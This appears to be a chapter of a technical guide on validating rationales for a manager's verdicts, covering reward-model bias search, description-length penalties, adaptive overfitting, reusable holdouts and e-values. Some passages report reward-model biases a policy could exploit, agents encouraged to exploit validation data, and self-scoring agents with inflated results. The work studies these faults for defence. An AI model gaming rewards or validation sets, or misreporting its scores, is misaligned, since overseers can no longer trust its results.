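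Researchers can also use legal rules to design test cases for a predictor. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij trained neural networks to decide claims under a fictional welfare law. The networks were right on 99.8% of ordinary cases. One condition for a claim was pensionable age, 60 for women and 65 for men. On cases that a network could decide correctly only if it had learned this condition, accuracy was 63.2%, presumably because few ordinary cases depended on age alone. Training on a different mix of cases raised this to 97.7% but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary cases. The developer needs a critic because he doesn't know the manager's conditions and so can't write tests for each one, as these researchers could for the law.

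### Automating the search for general faults

When a critic finds individual failures, the developer still has to work out what they have in common. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) also automated that step in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They looked for features of a chatbot's answers that a reward model favoured but a better judge disfavoured. Human judgements would have been expensive, so they used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the better judge.

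For each of 20 topics, the researchers collected answers to a set of questions and had a reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, score them. A language model read the answers and scores and suggested features that the high-scoring answers tended to share. Another model then rewrote answers to add or remove each feature. A feature counted as a bias if answers with it scored higher on average than the versions without it, but the judge preferred them less than half the time. The program kept the most promising features, had a model suggest variations on them, and repeated the process.

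One finding was that the reward model often favoured answers with extra spaces between words. The search began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, then moved on to repeated words, which lowered it further. The next variation, extra spacing, raised the score by 0.91 on average. A search limited to its initial ideas would have missed this. The researchers also compared searches that went through several rounds of variation with one that made the same number of attempts using only initial ideas. The searches with several rounds did better, but the researchers ran each version only once.

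Wang and colleagues checked the surviving features on new questions, using rewrites by three different models and correcting for the number of features tested. After they removed duplicates and features that people might not mind, 17 features from seven topics remained. They tested these on another set of unseen questions, and ten passed. This last test used a stricter threshold, so some of the seven that failed may be real, but a developer who stopped after the first check would have accepted all 17.

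A feature that passes may still be too narrow. In answers about made-up events, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores for invented quotations from officials. The researchers suspected a broader problem, so they tested invented details of any kind. Adding these raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them only 16% of the time. Similarly, the invented manager's dislike of blame might be part of a wider dislike of defensive replies. The critic could test this with drafts that make excuses for the company without blaming the customer.

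The researchers point out that their method can compare any two models. The developer could therefore use it to compare A with his black-box predictor and find what the drafts they disagree on have in common, instead of reading those drafts himself. He would still need the manager's verdicts on new examples.

Other researchers look for individual failures and retrain the model on them. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report that a reward model can serve as its own adversary, without anyone listing the features it might get wrong. He et al., whose explanations of reward models were described in the previous section, identified six suspected biases and wrote them into answers that people had rejected. Retraining the reward model RM-Mistral-7B on these altered answers raised its score on a test of such faults from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount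 of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on finding the biases. The developer should similarly compare his revised rationale with one written from the same number of additional ordinary verdicts.

### What a failed search can show

Suppose the invented developer also asks the critic for 30 realistic drafts that contain no apology but that the manager would approve. A implies that she will reject them all. She approves five. Noise alone would lead her to approve five or more about 18% of the time. When she reviews those five again, she rejects them all, so the critic has found no confirmed counterexample.

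If she would usually approve a share p of drafts like these, each draft has a probability of 0.81p of being a counterexample that she confirms by approving it twice. The chance of finding none in 30 is:

(1 − 0.81p)³⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 12%, so the developer can be reasonably confident that A is wrong on fewer than 12% of such drafts, provided the drafts are independent examples and not variations on a few ideas.

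But the 12% limit applies only to drafts like the ones this critic writes. A's error rate could be higher in ordinary mail, which may contain common kinds of draft that the critic never considered. For instance, if none of the 30 drafts sympathised with the customer without apologising, the search gives no evidence about whether sympathy alone would satisfy the manager.

A failed search is also more reassuring when the critic is skilled. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that A has a serious fault of the kind he asked the critic to find. If the critic would find such a fault 80% of the time, a failed search lowers the probability to 17%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the probability is still 44%.

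He can get some idea of the critic's skill by planting faults. A model could judge drafts according to A with one secret exception, and he could count how often the critic finds it. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on the first stage of their search. They altered a reward model's scores to favour a simple feature, such as opening with "Sure", and added random noise. The language model could still suggest the right feature when the noise was much larger than the effect, but it was more likely to miss features that were rare or nearly universal among the answers. Each result rests on only ten trials, so the rates are rough.

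The developer can plant only exceptions he can imagine. A critic will probably find these more often than exceptions the developer hasn't thought of, so its success rate on planted exceptions is likely to overstate its skill.

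## Penalising complicated rationales

In the invented example, the developer has already added one clause to rationale A, the apology rule. If the critic keeps finding counterexamples, the developer will be tempted to add a clause for each. He could end up with something like rationale C, which used 20 exceptions to fit the first 100 verdicts perfectly but scored only 70% on the held-out ones. He can guard against this before using any held-out judgements by adding a complexity penalty to each rationale's errors and preferring the rationale with the lowest total.

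### Why enough exceptions fit anything

Any two drafts differ in some way, so the developer can always write an exception that applies to one draft and no other. With enough exceptions, he could reproduce any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of verdicts on 100 drafts, including one generated by coin tosses.

Programs that rewrite prompts to raise a score on example cases have the same problem. *TextReg* (2026) reports that overfitted prompts often grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions that fit only the examples. Such a prompt can do well on held-out cases from the same source but worse on harder or slightly different tasks, so a random split may not reveal the overfitting.

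### The invented verdicts in bits

The minimum description length principle treats a rationale as a way to shorten a message. Suppose the developer wants to send the 100 verdicts to a colleague who already has the drafts. He could send a rationale, from which she can work out most of the verdicts, and then correct the ones it gets wrong. The best rationale gives the shortest message:

total = L(R) + L(verdicts | R)

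L(R) is the length of the rationale and L(verdicts | R) is the length of the corrections, both measured in bits (0s and 1s). An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p, so likely outcomes take few bits and unlikely ones take many.

The manager approved 60 of the drafts and rejected 40. Without a rationale, her verdicts cost:

100 × (−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 97.1 bits

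If the developer and his colleague have agreed on a numbered list of 1,000 one-clause rationales, he can send A as a number, which takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A is wrong on 20 drafts, so the corrections cost:

100 × (−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8) ≈ 72.2 bits

C starts with the same 10 bits. Each exception then takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to identify one of the 100 drafts. C leaves no errors to correct.

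| Message | Rationale | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 0 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
| A | 10 | 72.2 | 82.2 |
| C | 10 + 132.9 | 0 | about 143 |

A shortens the message, while C makes it longer than sending the verdicts without a rationale. Each of C's exceptions adds 6.6 bits but saves an average of only 3.6 bits in corrections.

Adding a clause can be worthwhile if it corrects several errors. Suppose the developer picks a clause from another list of 1,000, so that specifying it takes 10 bits. Correcting one of A's 20 errors saves about 2 bits, while correcting five saves about 11. He should therefore add a clause about blaming the customer only if it would correct at least five of these errors.

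### How to interpret the totals

The totals are also a form of Bayesian reasoning. Bayes' rule says that the probability of a rationale, given the verdicts, is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the verdicts:

P(R | verdicts) ∝ P(R) × P(verdicts | R)

Taking −log₂ of the right-hand side gives the lengths of the two parts of the message. A length of 10 bits for A corresponds to a prior probability of about one in a thousand. A's total is 14.9 bits lower than the total with no rationale. If the developer initially thought it equally likely that there was a pattern on his list and that there was none, it is now about 30,000 times as probable that the manager follows A, with some errors, as that her verdicts have no pattern.

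Those odds don't show whether A is better than rationale B, the length rule. B is also a single clause, so it has the same 10-bit penalty as A, and the penalty can't separate them. The totals also don't reflect which errors matter most to the manager.

C also looks worse than it is because the code records the order of its exceptions, which doesn't matter. Specifying which 20 of the 100 drafts are exceptions takes only about 69 bits, plus 6.7 to say that there are 20, which brings C's total to 85.5 bits. But if the developer encodes A's errors the same way, A's total is also 85.5 bits, because a list of exceptions and a list of errors contain the same information. C's exceptions therefore explain no more than a list of A's mistakes would. Writing them as conditions in words would probably take more bits.

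The size of the list matters too. A saves 24.9 bits in corrections, so it would not be worth sending if the developer had to pick it from more than about 30 million candidates. An ordinary sentence can easily take that many bits to encode. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used a language model to calculate how probable various prompts were. "Does this input contain hate speech?" took about 57 bits with no context, and 39 when the model had first read that the task was to detect hate speech. If A took 39 bits, its total would be 111, worse than having no rationale. With 200 drafts and the same error rate, A would save almost 50 bits in corrections and be worth sending again. The developer therefore has to decide how to count a rationale's bits before he sees the verdicts. Otherwise he could choose a method that gives his favourite a low count.

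### Why counting parameters can fail

Many researchers use the Akaike information criterion, a simpler penalty that counts a model's adjustable parameters:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that the criterion explains why simplicity matters for prediction, because its penalty corrects for the overfitting that each parameter allows. On their reading, preferring a simple model doesn't require assuming that the world is simple.

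However, the criterion would choose C over A. It adds a penalty of about 1.4 bits for each parameter. If we count the error rate as one parameter and each exception as another, A's total is 73.6 bits and C's is 30.3. The Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty per parameter grows with the amount of data, would also choose C, with a total of 69.8 bits against 75.5 for A. These criteria suit models with a few parameters that can be adjusted smoothly. They don't penalise the freedom to choose each exception after seeing which drafts A got wrong.

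Parameter counts can mislead even with conventional models. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two theories of how people value lotteries, each with two parameters. In expected utility, both parameters affect how strongly the value of money curves. The rival theory's parameters have more distinct effects, so it can fit a wider range of answers. Cueva simulated answers to 50 lotteries 10,000 times for each theory and checked how often each method identified the theory that had produced them. When expected utility had produced the answers, both parameter-counting criteria were right 48% of the time, cross-validation 68%, and description length 99%. When the more flexible theory had produced them, all the methods were right about 99% of the time.

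The version of description length that Cueva uses measures flexibility directly:

total = −log P(data | best fit to the data) + log Σ P(u | best fit to u)

The sum covers every dataset u that could have occurred. If the developer can add unlimited exceptions, he can fit each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of verdicts perfectly, so every term in the sum is 1 and the penalty is 100 bits. Sending 100 verdicts one by one with no rationale takes the same number of bits. Restrictiveness, discussed earlier, also tests a theory on made-up data, but Cueva's penalty combines flexibility and fit in a single total. The sum is impractical to calculate for a language model that can write any sentence.

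### What a short description guarantees

A short list of candidates also limits how far a rationale's score can fall on new cases. If N is the number of candidates and n the number of fitted cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rationale on the list satisfies:

error on new cases ≤ error on fitted cases + √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/2n)

This assumes that the fitted cases are independent and come from the same mix as the new ones. With 1,000 candidates, 100 drafts and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.22, so A's error rate on new drafts should be at most 42%. For a rule with 20 exceptions, N is 1,000 × 100²⁰ and the limit is 71%, which is too high to be useful. A's limit is also slightly worse than the 40% error rate of always predicting approval. The held-out test was much more informative: it estimated A's error rate at 22%, plus or minus eight percentage points.

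Such bounds can be tighter with more data. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to descriptions. The researchers replaced ln N with a penalty based on how improbable a language model found the prompt, so natural phrases were penalised less than strings of unrelated words. For hand-written prompts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error was 24.3% in training and 25.6% in testing. The bound was 31.9%, compared with 44.8% when all prompts of the same length were treated as equally likely. The researchers also randomly changed some of the training labels and then had a program search for prompts. Training and test accuracy fell together, which suggests that the prompts couldn't fit the altered labels.

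Madras and colleagues tried to get useful bounds from only 150 to 300 examples of possible hate speech. Their best bound was 46.8%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which a search found by minimising the bound. A search for accuracy alone produced a much longer question about hatred towards specific groups and the intent to cause harm. The longer prompt had a lower training error than the short one (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1% against 11.2%). This is consistent with overfitting, although the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap.

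In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a bound that depends on the prompt's length in tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads. Akinwande and colleagues had published a generalisation result for prompting three years earlier, although Yu, Liu and colleagues call theirs the first. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their bound would require more than 180,000 judgements to guarantee that a 20-token rationale's score was within ten points of its true accuracy. They also proved that a model and a set of cases can be constructed so that some prompt fits the sample almost perfectly but fails almost everywhere else. For 100 cases, a prompt of about 40 tokens would be enough. Few real readers would behave like this model, but the proof illustrates how much the meaning of a short text can depend on its reader.

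### When the reader supplies the content

"She approves good replies" is shorter than rationale A and would get a small penalty under almost any measure of complexity. The reader learns almost nothing about this manager from it, yet a capable model might match many of her verdicts because it already has a concept of a good reply. OpenAI's ARGO rubrics became simpler during training partly by leaving more to the judge. A penalty on length alone encourages this because it ignores whatever the reader has to fill in.

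The bounds don't remove this difficulty. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't explain how CLIP acquired the knowledge that lets short prompts work. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) gives a bound that applies only when the prompt contains enough information for the model to infer the task. A cap on the number of principles is also a weak safeguard. Findeis and colleagues look for the list of at most n principles that best reproduces people's choices, so a vague principle counts the same towards the limit as a precise one.

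The developer could use a fixed, weaker reader that understands the words but knows little about customer service. It would have to guess what "good" means, but could still check whether a draft apologises. However, a weak reader may fail to follow a rationale that a stronger one could use, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did with the principles for reversed preferences.

Using several models as readers helps reveal vague wording. If "good" means warm to one model and efficient to another, their verdicts will differ. But models trained on similar text may share an idea of good service that isn't in the rationale, so agreement between them doesn't prove the wording is precise.

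A better remedy is to use the reader without the rationale as a baseline, as in the held-out test, and to charge for the rationale's length as well:

gain = L(verdicts | reader alone) − L(verdicts | reader and R) − L(R)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader gets 70 of the 100 fitted verdicts right without a rationale. Correcting its errors takes 88.1 bits. Given "she approves good replies", it gets 71 right, and the corrections take 86.9 bits. If the sentence itself takes 10 bits, the total rises to 96.9, so the message is shorter without it. With A, the total is still 82.2 bits, but A now saves only about 6 bits instead of 14.9, because the reader could already predict some of what A predicts.

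An experiment on artificial preferences by Findeis and colleagues supports this approach. Their principles greatly improved a model's agreement with arbitrary preferences, such as cats over dogs, and with preferences for false or rude answers. The principles made little difference for truthful, helpful and polite answers, which the model already favoured.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, measured description length by how much a fresh, knowledgeable reader needed to be told. They had an AI agent try many ways of training a model and check each against the same validation data. A second agent summarised the best strategy, and a third tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data, without seeing the validation data. Summaries of at most 32 tokens were enough at 38 of 41 points in the search. With no summary, the third agent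 did only as well as the first agent's opening attempt, so its general knowledge couldn't account for the success.

The researchers then encouraged agents to exploit the validation data. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. None of these 38 inflated results could be reproduced from a 128-token summary, but the same check wrongly flagged six of the other 64. The invented developer could ask for a 30-word summary of C and give it to a reader that had never seen the manager's verdicts. If C's advantage on the first 100 drafts disappeared when the reader used the summary, this would suggest that the advantage depended on details of those drafts. It could also disappear because the manager's real policy was too complicated to summarise in 30 words.

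### Letting people judge which rationales are plausible

The penalties so far depend on a price list or a language model to say which rationales are likely. Imitative generalisation, a proposal that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano set out in 2021, relies on human judgement instead. *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces the idea to Christiano's concern that neural networks start with the wrong prior, "one that fails to really capture our beliefs". The method looks for a readable hypothesis z that maximises:

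log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z)

P_H(z) is how plausible a person finds hypothesis z before seeing the data. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability she would give to label y for case x if she relied on z. The calculation is the same as before, except that higher scores are now better and a person supplies both the prior and the label probabilities.

Barnes gives the example of photographs of dogs in which every husky is standing on snow. A neural network might learn to label a dog a husky whenever the lower half of the photograph is white. A person would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Both hypotheses fit the photographs, but only the second also works for a husky on grass. In the full proposal, models learn to imitate people's judgements of how plausible a hypothesis is and how well it fits the data, so that a program can search through many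 hypotheses. People then use the best hypothesis to label new cases, and a final model learns from those labels.

The proposal was intended for AI systems that have learned from more data than any person could read. Barnes described it as a research proposal rather than a finished algorithm. People can often say whether a change makes a hypothesis more plausible, but they would struggle to assign a probability to a long text whose claims depend on one another. A long hypothesis might also need to include a neural network, and people would then have to check that the labels on its parts were accurate.

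For the invented manager, a person's prior would probably count against C, since 20 unrelated exceptions are unlikely to all be real policies. But it would also count against true explanations that sound implausible, such as the effect of position on the shoppers' choice of stockings.

### If her reasons really are complicated

People often have complicated reasons. A manager may have one policy for angry customers, another for large refunds and several more that she has never written down. A strong penalty could remove all of these policies from the rationale and leave it simple but false. If the developer counted each bit of the rationale three times, the total for rationale A would be about 102 bits, more than the 97.1 bits needed with no rationale. He would then wrongly conclude that her verdicts had no pattern.

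The objection is strongest when there are few verdicts. Suppose the manager insists on a phone number in replies to customers who threaten legal action. Such replies make up two drafts in every 100, and A gets both wrong. A clause about them takes 10 bits to state but saves only about 4 on 100 drafts, so the developer would leave it out. On 300 drafts it would save more than 12 bits, and he would include it. The number of bits needed to state a policy stays the same as verdicts accumulate, while the savings grow, so the penalty delays adding a real policy but doesn't rule it out.

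In Cueva's simulations, the penalty almost always identified the more flexible theory when that theory had produced the answers, which is encouraging. But the true theory was always one of the two candidates, whereas the manager's real policy may not be on the developer's list. The developer could use cross-validation on the first 100 drafts to find which strength of penalty predicts best with about that much data, but he wouldn't learn from this how complicated her reasons are. There is also a formal proof that even the right amount of simplicity wouldn't separate her values from her biases.

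A developer who has only 100 drafts and can't distinguish the clause about legal threats from C's accidental exceptions can reasonably leave it out. But he shouldn't then describe A as the manager's full policy, and a rule that rarely applies may be the one she most wants the system to follow. If he suspects that she judges replies to legal threats differently, he can ask her to judge 20 more of them. That would give him enough evidence to decide on the clause without waiting for another 1,000 ordinary drafts.

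## What happens when the same held-out judgements are used again and again

The invented developer has tested rationales A, B and C once on 100 held-out drafts, and A, the apology rule, was right on 78 of them. He now has several ideas for improving A, and a language model that can write a hundred more versions in a few minutes. He could score every version on the same 100 drafts and keep the best. But he learns something about those particular drafts from each score. If he uses that information to choose or write the next version, his scores will rise even if the rationales get no better at predicting the manager's verdicts on new drafts, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

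### Picking the luckiest of many rationales

Some of the inflation comes from choosing the highest score. Suppose the model writes 20 versions of A, none better or worse than A, and each version's verdict differs from A's on ten of the held-out drafts. A typical version will be right on five of its ten drafts, but the luckiest of the 20 will probably be right on about eight. That version will score about 84%, nearly six points more than A, but it will do no better than A on new drafts.

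If the developer writes the whole list before he sees any scores, he can calculate how far luck might mislead him. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a two-sided version of the bound used earlier for a list of candidate rationales. With k rationales and n independent verdicts, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within this margin of the true accuracy:

ε = √(ln(40k)/2n)

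With 100 verdicts, the margin is 13.6 points for one rationale and 23.0 points for 1,000. The 13.6-point margin is wider than the eight points given earlier for A because this bound holds whatever the true accuracy is. Testing 1,000 rationales instead of one less than doubles the margin because k is inside a logarithm.

### How 100 useless rationales can score 79%

That calculation no longer applies once the developer uses the scores to write new rationales. To take an extreme case, suppose he collects 100 rationales that have nothing to do with the manager's reasons, such as "she approves drafts whose third word has an even number of letters". Each is as likely to be right as wrong on any draft, like a coin flip. He then does the following:

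1. He scores all 100 rationales on the 100 held-out drafts.
2. He reverses every rationale that scored below half, so that "even" becomes "odd" in the example.
3. He combines them into one rationale, which implies approval if most of the 100 do.

A coin-flip rationale is right on 50 of the 100 drafts on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Its average distance from 50, in either direction, is 5 × √(2/π), or about 4. After the reversals, every rationale that differs from 50 is above it, so the average rationale is right on about 54 drafts.

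Now take a single held-out draft. Each of the 100 rationales has about a 54% chance of being right about it, so the number of correct votes averages 54, again with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is right unless the number of correct votes falls about 0.8 standard deviations below its average. Under the normal approximation, the chance that the majority is right is 79%. For k rationales and n drafts, the general formula is:

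reported accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/πn))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its average. With 400 useless rationales instead of 100, the reported accuracy would be about 94%.

Reversing a random guess leaves it random, so the combined rationale is right half the time on new drafts, and its reported 79% is 29 points too high. It was only the 101st rationale the developer scored. If he had written all 101 before scoring any, the margin of error would have been about 20 points.

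Blum and Hardt describe almost the same procedure as an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards, except that their attacker discards low-scoring entries instead of reversing them. The attack causes an error that grows with √(k/n), compared with only √((log k)/n) for a list written in advance.

A developer who keeps every clause that raises the held-out score and drops every clause that lowers it is slowly doing much the same thing as collecting rules about the third word, which no sensible developer would do. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) give a similar example of a scientist who tests many weak hypotheses on one dataset and combines them into a strong one. They think an honest but careless scientist could easily make this mistake. They point out that cross-validation doesn't prevent it, because testing each hypothesis on a different random part of the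 same data still gradually reveals the data.

### Counting what the developer has learned

The developer can reuse his held-out verdicts more safely if he learns less from each test. If everything he has learned from them so far fits in b bits, he could have learned at most 2ᵇ different things, and so could have written at most 2ᵇ different rationales next. The bound holds again if he replaces k with the number of all the rationales he might have written. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general form of this argument.

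Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, used it to build a system that tells developers how many labelled examples they need before they start. The table applies the same reasoning to ten rationales, with a 95% guarantee that every score is within ten points of the true accuracy:

| How the developer tests | Verdicts needed |
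|---|---|
| One rationale, once | 185 |
| Ten rationales, all written in advance | 300 |
| Ten in turn, told only pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 300 |
| Ten in turn, told only pass or fail, never stopping early | 566 |
| Ten in turn, with fresh verdicts for each | 3,000 |
| Ten in turn, told the exact score each time | about 3,900 |

If each round returns only a pass or a fail, the developer has two ways to continue, so over ten rounds he could have written about 2,000 different rationales. An exact score on 100 drafts has 101 possible values, which allows far more rationales. Under this guarantee, a developer who insists on seeing exact scores would do better to collect fresh verdicts every time. But these figures are worst cases, so the guarantee holds even if he uses everything he learns in the most misleading way possible.

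### Revealing only pass or fail

Nakkiran and Błasiok's proposal, the generic holdout, is the easiest of these methods to use with few verdicts. The developer may do whatever he likes with the drafts in the first half of his data. When he has a rationale he believes in, a colleague or a program checks it against the held-out half and tells him only whether it reached a pass mark chosen in advance. He can revise it and try again, up to a maximum of s attempts, and must stop after k passes. If a bad rationale has a probability p of passing any single test, the probability that he ever accepts a bad one is at most:

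sᵏ · p

If he stops at the first pass, this is s × p, the same as for a list written in advance. He writes each rationale after hearing the result of the last one, but until the first pass that result is always "fail". He could therefore have written the whole sequence at the start by assuming that every rationale would fail.

Suppose he wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a rationale that is no better than always predicting approval, which is right on 60% of the manager's drafts. With 100 held-out drafts, the pass mark depends on the number of attempts:

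| Attempts allowed | Pass mark | Chance that a rationale with 78% true accuracy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 99% |
| 10 | 73 | 91% |
| 100 | 77 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 79 | 46% |

Ten attempts raise his pass mark by only four points. The trick with coin flips would also fail, because none of the useless rationales would come close to 69, and he would learn nothing that could help him combine them.

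A pass doesn't tell him how accurate the rationale is, so Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping a further set of data to measure its accuracy. If he wanted to keep testing after the first pass and get a second within ten attempts, each test would have to be as strict as if he had 100 attempts, which would raise the pass mark to 77.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where people want to see a score and not just a pass. It works as follows:

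1. Choose a step size, such as five points, and record the best score so far.
2. If a new rationale beats that score by more than the step, report its score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

A developer whose rationale falls just short of the record learns nothing more than that. The record can rise only a limited number of times, so even a very long series of attempts reveals little about the verdicts. Blum and Hardt proved that the reported record stays close to the true accuracy of the best rationale so far. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, but it shrinks slowly as verdicts are added, in inverse proportion to the cube root of their number. With ten-point steps, the developer would need about 3,800 verdicts to guarantee that the record is within 20 points of the true accuracy after ten attempts.

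Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own step size, which is sensible to use even with 100 verdicts. It reports a new score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two rationales. If a revision and rationale A disagree on 15 of the 100 drafts, the standard error is about four points, so the revision would have to be right on at least ten of the 15. Blum and Hardt call this test mainly heuristic. In their simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard soon reported badly inflated scores, while this version stayed roughly as accurate as expected for that many random entries.

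A team needs to share one Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Five language-model agents that each keep their own record and then share their results would increase the data needed in the same way.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout compares a rationale's score on the drafts used to write it with its score on the held-out drafts. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, has four steps:

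1. Calculate both scores.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added to it, report only the score on the writing drafts.
3. Otherwise, report the held-out score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of ten points, the developer would see A's 80% from the first half and learn only that its held-out score was similar. For rationale C, which fitted the first half perfectly but scored 70% on the second, he would see a figure near 70% and use up one unit of his budget. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data, and here it stops him from learning much about any one verdict.

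In theory, the number of rationales the method can check grows exponentially with the number of verdicts, as long as few of the rationales are overfitted. But the guarantee needs very large datasets. For 100 rationales, a ten-point error, 95% confidence and a budget of one, Dwork and colleagues' formula requires about 1.4 million verdicts. They say tighter calculations are possible, but the figure would have to fall several thousandfold to help a developer with a few hundred verdicts.

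### Testing each verdict as it arrives

The manager judges new drafts every day, so the developer could also test a rationale on each verdict as she gives it and stop when he has enough evidence. With an ordinary significance test, this would produce false positives too often. He can avoid this problem by using e-values, which are numbers that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the claim being tested is false. He can multiply the e-values from successive tests, and if the claim is false, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

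The total works like the winnings of a gambler who bets on the rationale. Suppose the developer claims that A is right more than 60% of the time, and the expected rate is about 78%. The gambler starts with 1. He multiplies his total by 0.78/0.60, or 1.3, each time A predicts a new verdict correctly, and by 0.22/0.40, or 0.55, each time it is wrong. If A were right on only 60% of drafts, the average multiplier would be 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 1, so he couldn't expect to gain. If A is right on 78%, he will reach 20 after about 40 drafts on average.

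The developer may look at the total after every draft and stop whenever he likes. If he revises the rationale, he has to start again from 1 on verdicts he hasn't yet seen. He also has to raise the target to allow for several attempts. With ten rationales the target would be 200, and a rationale that is right 78% of the time would take just over 70 drafts on average to reach it. Each rationale needs fresh verdicts, so this method suits a developer who has a steady supply of them and few rationales to test.

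*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system in which language models test scientific hypotheses using e-values. One model proposes something that should be true if the hypothesis is, such as a link between a gene's activity and a disease. Another model analyses the data and calculates a p-value, which a formula converts into an e-value. The first model sees only descriptions of the datasets, because each test must use data that played no part in choosing it.

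The researchers scrambled their datasets to create false hypotheses and set POPPER's target error rate at 10%. On three benchmarks, POPPER accepted between 8% and 10% of these hypotheses. When the researchers used a traditional method to combine the p-values instead, the error rate was between 17% and 31%. POPPER accepted between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses.

The mathematical guarantee means little if the tests are irrelevant. When Huang and colleagues removed the step that checks whether each test follows from the hypothesis, the error rate rose to 34% on one benchmark. It reached 78% with a weaker language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The developer's test is less exposed to this problem because he compares one implied verdict with one recorded verdict and needs no model to decide whether the comparison is relevant. He would face the same risk if he had a model invent indirect tests of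 A.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

The theory describes what could go wrong, but for some years the evidence from machine learning was reassuring. Thousands of researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same few public test sets. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) summarises two replications from that year. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell, but the newer models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones, which would be unlikely if their lead had come from overfitting. Yadav and Bottou found no overfitting on a new test set of handwritten digits.

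Blum and Hardt had seen something similar in a Kaggle competition to predict the quality of photographs. The 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions, and their public leaderboard scores differed from their hidden test set scores by no more than chance would produce. One explanation they suggest is that people often use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best, which is roughly what the Ladder does.

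Another explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that models tend to make the same mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if they had made their mistakes independently. When models are this similar, their scores have less room to differ by luck. In the invented case, if each of the 20 versions of A had disagreed with A on only two drafts instead of ten, none could have beaten it by more than two points.

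Neither explanation is very reassuring for a developer with 100 verdicts. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a typical model's score is about 0.2 percentage points, while A's is 4.1. Luck that would barely change a ranking on ImageNet could easily decide which rationale the developer picks. He can limit this by keeping his revisions small, but a language model asked for fresh ideas will write rationales that differ from one another much more.

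The evidence from AI agents is more worrying, though also harder to interpret. In the benchmark MLE-bench, agents enter past Kaggle competitions. An agent repeatedly revises a program and scores it on validation data, then submits its best version. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Toledo and colleagues that agents would have won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of their attempts if they had chosen their final program by its test score instead of its validation score. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because choosing by test score also takes advantage of luck in the test set. But earlier researchers had also found that agents' results got worse when they searched for longer, as one would expect from overfitting.

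Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reproduced this pattern on 30 competitions and then tried to remove it. In the version that reproduced it, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. In the improved version, a separate program scored every attempt on the same hidden examples, and chose the final submission using other examples that the search had never touched. The table shows how the agents ranked against the people who had entered the competitions, where 100 is the best:

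| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden, fixed examples | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With hidden scoring, the agents kept improving. It also made little difference whether the program chose the final submission using the search examples or the untouched ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy scoring, such as lucky data splits and bugs that produced perfect scores, rather than from agents learning the details of a fixed validation set. They add that real overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

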